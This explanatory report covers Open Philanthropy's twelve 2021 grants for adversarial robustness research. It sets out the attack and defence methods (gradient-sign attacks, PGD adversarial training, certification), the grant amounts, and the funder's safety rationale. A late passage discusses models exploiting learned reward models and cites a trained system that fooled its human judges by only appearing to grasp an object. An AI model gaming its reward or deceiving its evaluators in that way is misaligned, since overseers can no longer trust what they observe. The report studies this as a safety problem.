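# Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants for adversarial robustness research at universities

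## What is adversarial robustness, and how is it measured?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck", because researchers can easily produce and count their failures. In 2021 the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended twelve grants, totaling about $5.4 million, to university researchers who study the problem, and described each as a way to improve AI safety. The field's basic concepts mostly date from 2013 to 2020, and some of the grantees helped develop them.

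### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such inputs for deep networks and presented them as a puzzle, because the same networks do well on pictures they have never seen but fail on pictures that look identical to those. The paper's tentative explanation was that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to virtually every ordinary image.

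The changes must be limited because anyone can "fool" a classifier by swapping a photograph of a dog for one of a truck. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a stated assumption about what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also include the attacker's goal. For a malware detector, the only mistake that matters may be letting a malicious program through. They advise assuming a "white-box" attacker, who has the complete model and knows how the defence works, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. A "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

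For images, the usual limit applies to each pixel separately. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then x′ is an adversarial example when the model mislabels it and

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The most common choice of ε is 8/255, which lets each value move up or down by at most eight of its 255 steps. This measure of distance, the largest change to any single value, is called ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"). The main alternative, ℓ2, is ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

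Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited". They argue that a model which fails even here will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, and that a precise rule gives researchers something to measure. They also see uses for it outside security. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst input may find it.

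The rule that an attack must stay close to the original input does not carry over well to chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that getting a picture of a cat classified as a dog is only interesting as an attack if the picture still looks like a cat. A harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to.

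Why should tiny changes have large effects at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reads the label off the sign of the total. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each of the others by the same amount, so that all 3,072 small effects push the score in one direction:

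$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each input, with the size of the change as before. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017$$

which is about 55 times less. If the original score was 0.5, the chosen change can flip the label with room to spare, and the random one practically never will, although every input has moved exactly as far in both cases. The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of inputs, so it gets worse with resolution: for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388.

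Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range, a large change that still leaves the digits readable. They argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly near any given image, because designers choose components with that property to make training easier. This suggested an attack that needs very little computation, the fast gradient sign method. It finds, for each pixel, the direction that increases the model's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. The attack worked on a wide variety of networks. It is unclear whether near-linearity is the full explanation, and Rando and colleagues wrote a decade later that the field had struggled to understand why the weakness exists.

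### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack on handwritten digits and reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the remedy into a general method, which most later defences adapt. (Aleksander Mądry and his co-author Dimitris Tsipras were both among the 2021 grantees.) Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss small, the loss L being a number that measures how wrong the model is on an image x with correct label y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

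$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here n is the number of training images, δᵢ is the change to image i, and the condition under "max" is the threat model, which allows no value in the image to move by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that does the most harm. The outer minimum is the defence, which chooses parameters for which even that change does little harm. If the whole quantity reached zero, no permitted attack on those images would succeed.

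Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one large one. With their settings for small photographs, on the scale from 0 to 255, it runs like this:

1. Add a random change between −8 and +8 to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each value, the direction that makes the model more wrong.
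3. Move every value by 2 in that direction.
4. Wherever a value has ended up more than 8 away from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2, until there have been seven steps in all.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The training algorithm then adjusts θ using the altered image and its correct label. Because this changes the model slightly, the algorithm must run a new attack for the next batch. Each attack adds seven gradient computations per update, so the method takes several times as much computation as normal training.

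Two parts of this method rest more on experiment than on proof. The first is the search for the worst change, which PGD might miss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The second is updating the model at the worst-case image. Danskin's theorem justifies this step, but ordinary neural networks violate its assumptions, and the practical argument is that the loss did go down.

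Their test on photographs used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. The same type of network reached 95.2% accuracy after normal training. After adversarial training it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, a figure known as clean accuracy. It got 50.0% right under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step version. This was a large advance in 2017, though they called the result "still far from satisfactory". The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scores 75.28% at the same limit. Bunzel also found that the clean accuracy of 96 robust models for this task was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

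### Robust accuracy and certified robustness

Figures such as 45.8% are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. An attack that succeeds on an image shows that the model is vulnerable there, but if the attack fails, a better one might still have worked. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

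A series of re-evaluations showed how loose the bound can be. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradients that attacks like PGD follow. This stops the attack without removing the adversarial examples, and an attacker who knows about it can get around it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test, AutoAttack, from four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. A third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the last uses random search instead of gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Among 49 models from recent papers, 48 scored lower than their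 developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. The model from Mądry and colleagues held up fairly well, dropping from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the PGD variants, which on its own would have made the model look highly robust, but 0.00% under the other. The two variants differ in the loss they try to increase, and a standard loss can produce gradients of practically zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow.

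Certified robustness comes at the problem from the other side. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given size can alter the model's answer on a particular input, whatever attack anybody invents later. Exact proofs for neural networks become unmanageable as the networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty by not looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, feed it many copies of an image with different random noise added to each, and return the label that comes up most often. The noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with standard deviation σ. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer of the smoothed classifier provably cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

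$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With only two labels this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a label that wins on 90% of noisy copies gives a radius of 0.64, and one that wins on 99% gives 1.16.

To sketch the proof for two labels, suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ too. The only known fact about the classifier is that it gave the top label to a fraction p_A of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the top label's share falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, and stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be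 guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability, not certainty. The noise also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0 they certified 12%. These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in the usual ℓ∞ tests. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 6.

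Certificates and attacks give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, respectively, and the two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The gap is usually much wider for photographs, and comparisons between defences mostly rely on attacks.

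### Distribution shift

Models also fail when no one is attacking them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as images from a different camera or country, or images taken in fog. Papers often use "robustness" to mean handling such shifts well, too, which causes confusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish corruption robustness from adversarial robustness by how each is measured. For common corruptions such as snow, blur and digital noise, they average a classifier's performance over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's worst-case performance on small changes tailored to it.

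A model can improve on one measure but not the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to shifts that arise naturally between datasets. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but it fell far short of closing the gap. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already defeated, still made a network noticeably more robust to everyday disturbances. Coefficient Giving's *AI Fellowship* page, which dates from the funder's years as Open Philanthropy, lists distributional shift and adversarial inputs as separate research problems under reliability.

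Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has always been its main funder. On 18 November 2025, it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

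## Which grants were made, and how large were they?

Between January and October 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended twelve grants for robustness research at eight universities, totaling $5,374,413. Each grant went to a university to support the work of one named researcher. Open Philanthropy usually describes its role as "recommending" grants; it picks them, and Good Ventures lists them in its portfolio. The last column of the table names the grant investigators, the staff members who examined a proposed grant and recommended it.

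| Month (2021) | University | Researcher | Amount | Term | Grant investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | 3 years | Olsson, Beckstead |
| February | MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey |
| February | UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey |
| February | UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey |
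| February | Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | 3 years | Olsson, Dewey |
| February | Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | 3 years | Olsson, Beckstead |
| May | Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | 3 years | Olsson |
| August | Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | 3 years | Olsson |
| August | Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | $330,792 | probably 3 years | – |
| August | University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | 3 years | – |
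| August | UC Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | $87,829 | – | – |
| October | University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | 3 years | – |
| **Total** | | | **$5,374,413** | | |

### Dates and investigators

The months are award dates. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the UC Santa Cruz grant under January 2021, the MIT grant under February, the two Stanford grants and the grants to Raghunathan and Jia under August, and the University of Washington grant under October. The months for the other five grants (to Song, Wagner, Hein, Brendel and Kolter) are less certain because they come from a third-party copy of the funder's data. An error in those months would affect the order of the table but not the grant amounts.

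The Tübingen dates can be partly checked against a newsletter of 15 July covering April to June, in which Open Philanthropy (2021) announced support for robustness research at MIT and Tübingen. The MIT award was made at least a month before that quarter began, so the funder evidently announced some grants well after making them. A February award to Tübingen would be consistent with such a delay.

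Open Philanthropy updated the figure for Raghunathan's grant to $87,829 in July 2023, so the original total may have been slightly different. Good Ventures' list has no term for Santurkar's grant, but it was probably three years, since the grant was for exactly the same amount as Tsipras's.

Catherine Olsson investigated at least eight of the twelve grants, worth $3,905,792, or 73% of the total. Daniel Dewey joined her on four of them, all to established professors, and Nick Beckstead joined her on the grants to Xie and Brendel, who were earlier in their careers. Open Philanthropy named no investigator for the later grants to Raghunathan and Schmidt. The investigators did not write the public descriptions but reviewed them, as did university staff, which may be one reason the descriptions contain so little.

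### Who received how much

Most of the grants are close to the same size. The median is $330,000, and seven of the twelve fall between $300,000 and $330,792, or about $100,000 to $110,000 a year. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 for Song, and the same sum for Wagner and Kolter. Hein received slightly less, and the two Stanford grants differ from $330,000 by only $792. Judging from these amounts, Open Philanthropy seems to have had a standard offer of about $110,000 a year for three years, which it adjusted slightly from case to case.

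Three grants were much larger than the others. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 for Mądry's research at MIT, more than four times the median. Schmidt received $730,000 and Brendel $590,000. These three grants account for 51% of the money and pull the mean up to about $448,000. Open Philanthropy published no explanation for the differences. Mądry may have had a larger group to pay for, and Schmidt and Brendel may have been setting up new ones.

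Adding up the grants by university gives a somewhat different order:

| University | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 1 | $1,430,000 | 27% |
| Tübingen | 2 | $890,000 | 17% |
| UC Berkeley | 3 | $747,829 | 14% |
| University of Washington | 1 | $730,000 | 14% |
| Stanford | 2 | $661,584 | 12% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | $330,000 | 6% |
| University of Southern California | 1 | $320,000 | 6% |
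| UC Santa Cruz | 1 | $265,000 | 5% |

Seven of the grants, with 37% of the money, went to four universities in California. Tübingen, in Germany, is the only recipient in the table outside the United States. Longterm Wiki, a website that copies grant records, also lists an Open Philanthropy grant to the University of Cambridge for machine learning research, worth $250,000 over four years from April 2021. The table omits this grant because its title does not mention robustness.

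The money was split almost evenly between early-career researchers and established professors. Open Philanthropy described the grants to Tsipras, Brendel, Schmidt, Jia and Xie as supporting "early-career research", and called Raghunathan's work postdoctoral. If Santurkar belongs with Tsipras, as their matching sums suggest, these seven researchers received $2,654,413, or 49% of the total. The five established professors received $2,720,000. More than half of that was the MIT grant, and the other four professors received $1,290,000 between them.

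### What a typical grant could pay for

People are usually a university laboratory's main cost, and Open Philanthropy's other grants suggest what one PhD student costs. In 2021 it also chose four PhD students from 397 applicants for its AI Fellowship, and expected to spend about $1,000,000 on them over five years, or about $50,000 per student per year. Open Philanthropy gave uncertain future tuition costs as one reason it could only estimate the total, so the figure includes tuition.

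Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $114,000 to Xie's lab for the "salaries and other costs" of two graduate students, or $57,000 each. The grant's term isn't given, but if it was meant to last one year, the cost per student roughly matches the earlier figure.

On either figure, $110,000 a year pays for about two PhD students and leaves little for anything else. Part of the grant also goes to overhead, which universities charge for shared costs such as buildings and administration, normally as a percentage added to the direct costs of the research. At a rate of 10%, which is typical of what private foundations allow, $110,000 would leave $100,000 for research, enough for two students at the fellowship rate. At 50%, closer to what US universities charge on federal grants, it would leave about $73,000, and the second student would need money from another source.

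By the same rough arithmetic, MIT's grant of about $477,000 a year would have covered nine students before overhead, and Schmidt's $243,000 a year would have covered nearly five. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists a three-year term for Jia's $320,000, or about $107,000 a year, again enough for two students. Raghunathan's $87,829 would have covered one postdoctoral researcher for perhaps a year. The comparison is less exact for Tübingen, because German doctoral students are usually employees and pay no tuition.

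If the Stanford terms match, eleven of the grants supplied about $1.76 million a year, enough to support at most about 35 students at the fellowship rate. The grant descriptions contain no budgets, and a professor could also spend the money on postdoctoral researchers or on the large amount of computing that adversarial training needs.

### Related grants outside the total

The total covers only university grants with "robustness" in their titles. Brendel's grant is a borderline case because Open Philanthropy lists it as "Robustness Research", whereas Hein's title includes "Adversarial Robustness Research". Without Brendel's grant, the total would be $4,784,413.

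The most important omission is a three-year, $1,500,000 grant to Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. The funder's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, says the grant was for research on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Open Philanthropy hoped the money would speed up technical progress and help train younger researchers in the field. Some of the work may well have concerned robustness, but neither the title nor the description mentions it. Including Liang's grant would raise the total to $6,874,413, and Stanford would overtake MIT as the largest recipient, with 31% of the money.

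The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning received $150,000 for work closer to the subject. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*, the institute planned to build a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning and analyse the risks in the design of such systems. The institute is not a university, and its grant was for machine learning security in general. Including the grant would raise the total by less than 3%.

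### The funder's other AI spending

According to an outside estimate from December 2021, Open Philanthropy spent about $68.5 million on AI risk over the previous twelve months, most of it in two large grants. The twelve robustness grants equal about 8% of that sum. The percentage is approximate because the robustness grants date from January to October, while the estimate covers a full year. The estimate also includes only part of some related grants, and may omit awards that Open Philanthropy had not yet announced.

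Robustness made up a much larger share of the grants by number than by money. By the same estimate, the funder's list included 26 AI grants, so if all twelve robustness grants were among them, they made up nearly half. Open Philanthropy therefore made many small grants for robustness research in 2021, while most of its AI money went elsewhere.

Single grants to other organisations were often larger than all twelve robustness grants together. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246 over five years, from January 2021, for a research centre that works on risks from advanced AI. The funder updated that amount in April 2024. Spread evenly, it comes to $2.4 million a year, about a third more than the combined annual funding from the eleven three-year robustness grants. Good Ventures also lists a January 2021 grant of $8,000,000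 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy recommended $9,420,000 in general support for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Those grants paid for whole organisations, so they are not quite comparable to funding for a professor's project. Among its October entries, alongside Schmidt's $730,000, Good Ventures lists a grant closer in scale, $425,800 for the Language Model Safety Fund to work on language models that do not behave as people intend.

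By early 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that it had made more than 310 grants, totalling over $450 million, for work on potential risks from advanced AI since the programme began. The twelve robustness grants of 2021 account for at most 4% of those grants and 1.2% of the money.

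## What reasons did Open Philanthropy give?

Open Philanthropy published almost no reasons for the 2021 grants. For the largest one, it wrote that the money would support Mądry's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety", and that the grant fell within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. It did not explain how more robust models would make AI safer, forecast what the research might achieve, or set criteria for judging the grant later.

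The other descriptions use nearly the same words. For Brendel, Open Philanthropy wrote "robustness" without "adversarial", which could include failures that involve no attacker. For Jia, it added "out-of-distribution generalization", which means performing well on data unlike the training data. "Early-career", which appears in five of the descriptions, probably describes the recipient rather than an additional aim, because Good Ventures omits it from the separate line that lists the purpose of Jia's grant.

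### What the funder wrote about similar work

Open Philanthropy had given fuller reasons for a much smaller sum, a $100,000 gift to Stanford for machine learning security research by Professor Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. It considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing excellent work, and it expected excellent work in this area to be "very important for AI safety". It also thought that more money for areas relevant to safety would move the field in a good direction, and called the gift "a small nudge" that way. It explained the link to safety in one sentence, saying that security research examines how models perform in the worst case, which seemed a promising way to ensure they do the right thing in general.

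Daniel Dewey, who co-investigated four of the 2021 grants, investigated that gift. He also handled a $2,351 contract that reimbursed four researchers for the technology costs of studying attacks a model's designers had not foreseen. Open Philanthropy believed the contract would speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness", and assumed, without arguing for it, that such progress was valuable. Dewey also investigated a $1,111,000 grant to Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, for which Open Philanthropy listed robustness as one of several topics, along with teaching AI systems human values.

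The fullest account is in the description of the AI Fellowship, the funder's programme for PhD students. The surviving version dates from 2021 or later, since it mentions the AI company Anthropic, which was founded that year. According to Coefficient Giving, staff chose research topics by imagining that people build very powerful AI systems with today's methods and asking what could go wrong. One answer was that a system in use will meet inputs unlike its training data, some designed to manipulate it, and may perform arbitrarily badly on them. The staff worried most about failures that lead a system to learn the wrong objective.

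They connected this to adversarial examples by treating ordinary testing as a very weak threat model, in which the "attacker" has no goal and can only draw samples from a fixed distribution. Adversarial examples assume a stronger attacker. By working through many such assumptions, researchers could learn which guarantees are possible, what trade-offs each involves, and whether machine learning can be made reliable at all. On this view, strong evidence that some kind of robustness is out of reach would also be useful.

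The staff also took adversarial examples as a sign that a system's learned concepts differ from the human concepts its designers intended. A classifier that labels a barely altered image of a dog as a truck has learned a concept that usually matches "dog" but is not the same. A system that had learned "harm" or "consent" in this way could pass every ordinary test and still act on the wrong concept. The staff cautioned, however, that not all work on the topics they listed would be relevant to alignment.

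### The investigators

Catherine Olsson, who investigated at least eight of the grants, had worked in this field herself. According to *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019), she had degrees in computer science and neuroscience and had been a research engineer at OpenAI and Google Brain before joining Open Philanthropy in January 2019. At Google Brain she worked on adversarial machine learning on the team of Ian Goodfellow, who had devised the fast gradient sign method with two colleagues. She also co-wrote *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest with far looser rules for attackers.

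Olsson gave her own reasons in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview two months before she changed jobs. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would fool a real system by changing every pixel a tiny amount, but called this a "real valuable toy problem" for improving the field's formal tools. Like the fellowship staff, she saw adversarial examples as evidence that current systems were not learning the concepts people hoped for. If powerful systems resembled current ones at all, she said, researchers would have to fix this first.

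Nick Beckstead, who joined Olsson on the grants to Xie and Brendel, was more of a generalist. He was one of two staff members who read fellowship applications, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that both knew the field in general terms but were not experts in any specific discipline. The technical case for the grants therefore probably came mostly from Olsson. However, her interview took place more than two years before the grants, and she may have changed her mind by then.

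### The argument, reconstructed

Open Philanthropy never published the argument below. It is a reconstruction from the gift to Boneh and Tramèr, the fellowship page and Olsson's interview:

1. Powerful AI systems will meet inputs unlike their training data, including some that exploit their weaknesses.
2. Their worst failures on such inputs could be very harmful, even if they perform well on average.
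3. Small changes to images are a simple model of these failures that researchers can study now.
4. What researchers learn from this model will carry over to more powerful systems.

If all four hold, paying for research on adversarial robustness reduces the risk from advanced AI.

### Unfamiliar inputs and serious failures

Powerful systems will almost certainly meet unfamiliar inputs. The fellowship staff expected more capable systems to face larger shifts between their training data and the inputs they meet in use, because people would use them in more settings and that use would itself change the world. More varied training data helps, but Taori and colleagues found that it was far from enough.

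Good average performance does not rule out bad failures either. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in the road when somebody is. In an alumni magazine profile, *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), Olsson also asked whether people could still stop the damage if an AI system in charge of important business or policy processes applied its full intelligence to carrying out a big mistake.

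But other safeguards can keep a model's error from causing an accident. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the designers of self-driving cars must plan for missing stop signs anyway, so the rest of the car has to be safe when the classifier is wrong. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which exposes hidden commands without any improvement to the model. Safeguards like these work when a person or a simpler mechanism can notice the mistake. They help less when nobody can check a system's work, which is the case Open Philanthropy was worried about.

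It is also unclear who would attack an AI system in a way that matters for alignment. The research nonprofit FAR.AI gave the most detailed answer, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many methods for aligning a powerful model depend on a helper model, often a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgments to score the main model's outputs. Training then pushes the main model towards high-scoring outputs, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake. This is an unintentional search for adversarial examples. FAR.AI notes that reward models for text give high scores to some gibberish, so developers have to penalise the main model for drifting too far from its starting point.

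People can correct the reward model during training by turning each exploit they notice into a new training example. A weak reward model might therefore require more human labour without making the result unsafe. FAR.AI accepts that correcting the model this way seems fairly easy as long as people recognise the exploits in time, but they sometimes don't. In one well-known case, training produced a system that fooled the people judging it by only appearing to grasp an object. FAR.AI therefore rated the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and low to medium for methods in which a model only imitates human examples.

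This argument is a better reason to care about robustness than the risk of someone maliciously altering images, but FAR.AI published it two years after the grants. The basic idea was already around in 2018, when Daniel Ziegler, then an engineer at OpenAI, said in the interview with Olsson that a safe system would have to withstand adversarial examples "or optimization pressure from other parts of the system". Still, crediting Open Philanthropy with the full argument would be a stretch. It is also an argument for making reward models robust, while most of the field in 2021 was studying robust image classifiers.

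### Small image changes as a model problem

The idea behind Olsson's phrase "toy problem" goes back to earlier research. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had chosen to study small changes to images because they expected results to be easy to evaluate and hoped that a solution would generalize to other problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so this account is first-hand. These reasons closely resemble the third and fourth premises above.

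The paper was mostly critical of what the field had done with the toy problem. It reported finding no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because their viewers don't mind. An attacker can also keep submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier, because they lower the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

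This criticism is a weaker objection to the grants than it looks, because Gilmer and colleagues were criticising papers that claimed to improve security, and they suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead. Goodfellow added in a footnote that research on small changes can be useful basic science if it reveals how deep networks work and where they fall short. Open Philanthropy's case for the grants required only that the failures be instructive, not that anyone attack a real system this way. Nicholas Carlini, one of Olsson's co-authors, defended the research on similar grounds in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He argued that nobody will profit from getting a cat classified as guacamole, but that the failure points to "something fundamental for all machine learning models".

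It is unclear whether the toy problem was ever easy. In a 2017 blog post, OpenAI had recommended adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. A year later, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that had turned out weaker than first reported. They did not expect a full solution, because computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. By 2021, AutoAttack had made results much more comparable, so researchers could at least measure progress, but the problem was still unsolved four years after OpenAI's post.

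### Would the methods carry over?

The last premise had the least support from the evidence available in 2021. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences essentially trained a model on the same kind of change used to test it, and didn't seem to help against other kinds. They tested the handwritten-digit model from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken using only the kinds of change it was designed to resist. When an attacker could freely change the background pixels but not the digit, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, an attack that needs no knowledge of the model. Half the time, six or fewer tries were enough to produce an error.

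Adversarial training can be applied to new kinds of changes even if a model already trained this way is not robust to them. Its inner maximization works with any set of permitted changes that an attack algorithm can search, so a researcher could include changes to the background and train again. But the researcher has to think of those changes beforehand, and the fellowship page was concerned with situations that designers fail to anticipate.

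Olsson certainly knew about this objection, because Gilmer and colleagues thank her for comments on their paper. Two months later she and her co-authors proposed their contest, which drops the limit on the size of the change. An attacker may submit any image that a panel of human judges unanimously calls a bird or a bicycle. The defender's model may answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it must satisfy

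$$f(x) \in \{\,y(x),\ \text{abstain}\,\} \quad \text{for every } x \in U$$

where f(x) is the model's answer, U is the set of all such unambiguous images, and y(x) is the label the judges give. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require 80% accuracy on a private set of normal images. Attackers get the complete model, and a defence that survives for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

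This is much stricter than robust accuracy. A classifier that withstands every permitted attack on 99% of its test images would have excellent robust accuracy, but a single confident mistake would lose it the contest. Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make confident mistakes because they thought this would protect against accidents as well as attacks. For a trial round they selected three fixed attacks. One, developed by Brendel and colleagues, alters individual pixels. Another, by a team that included Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, rotates and shifts whole images, so Olsson knew that these three later grantees had already looked beyond small pixel changes.

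In the 2018 interview she said that the "make small changes to images" approach was still fruitful but starting to show weaknesses, and that the field would need a more realistic threat model. If she still thought so in 2021, she was probably betting that good researchers would move on to better problems, rather than that their existing defences would work on powerful AI. The published descriptions don't require this shift, so a grantee could have spent all three years on small changes to CIFAR-10 images and stayed within the stated purpose.

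### What could extra money add?

Even if all four premises hold, the grants would achieve little if the problem would be solved without them, for example because models become robust as they become more capable. After the grants were made, FAR.AI tested this possibility on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. FAR.AI trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games. This evidence comes from Go alone, but KataGo's superhuman skill evidently did not make it robust. FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%.

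FAR.AI nevertheless doubted that funding more standard robustness research was the best response. Many machine learning researchers already worked on the subject and had made only modest progress, and FAR.AI considered image classification a poor stand-in for transformative AI. It was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved can be fooled, because few people were studying them. Standard robustness research was crowded well before 2021. Gilmer and colleagues cite about 70 papers on small changes, most of them from the previous two years.

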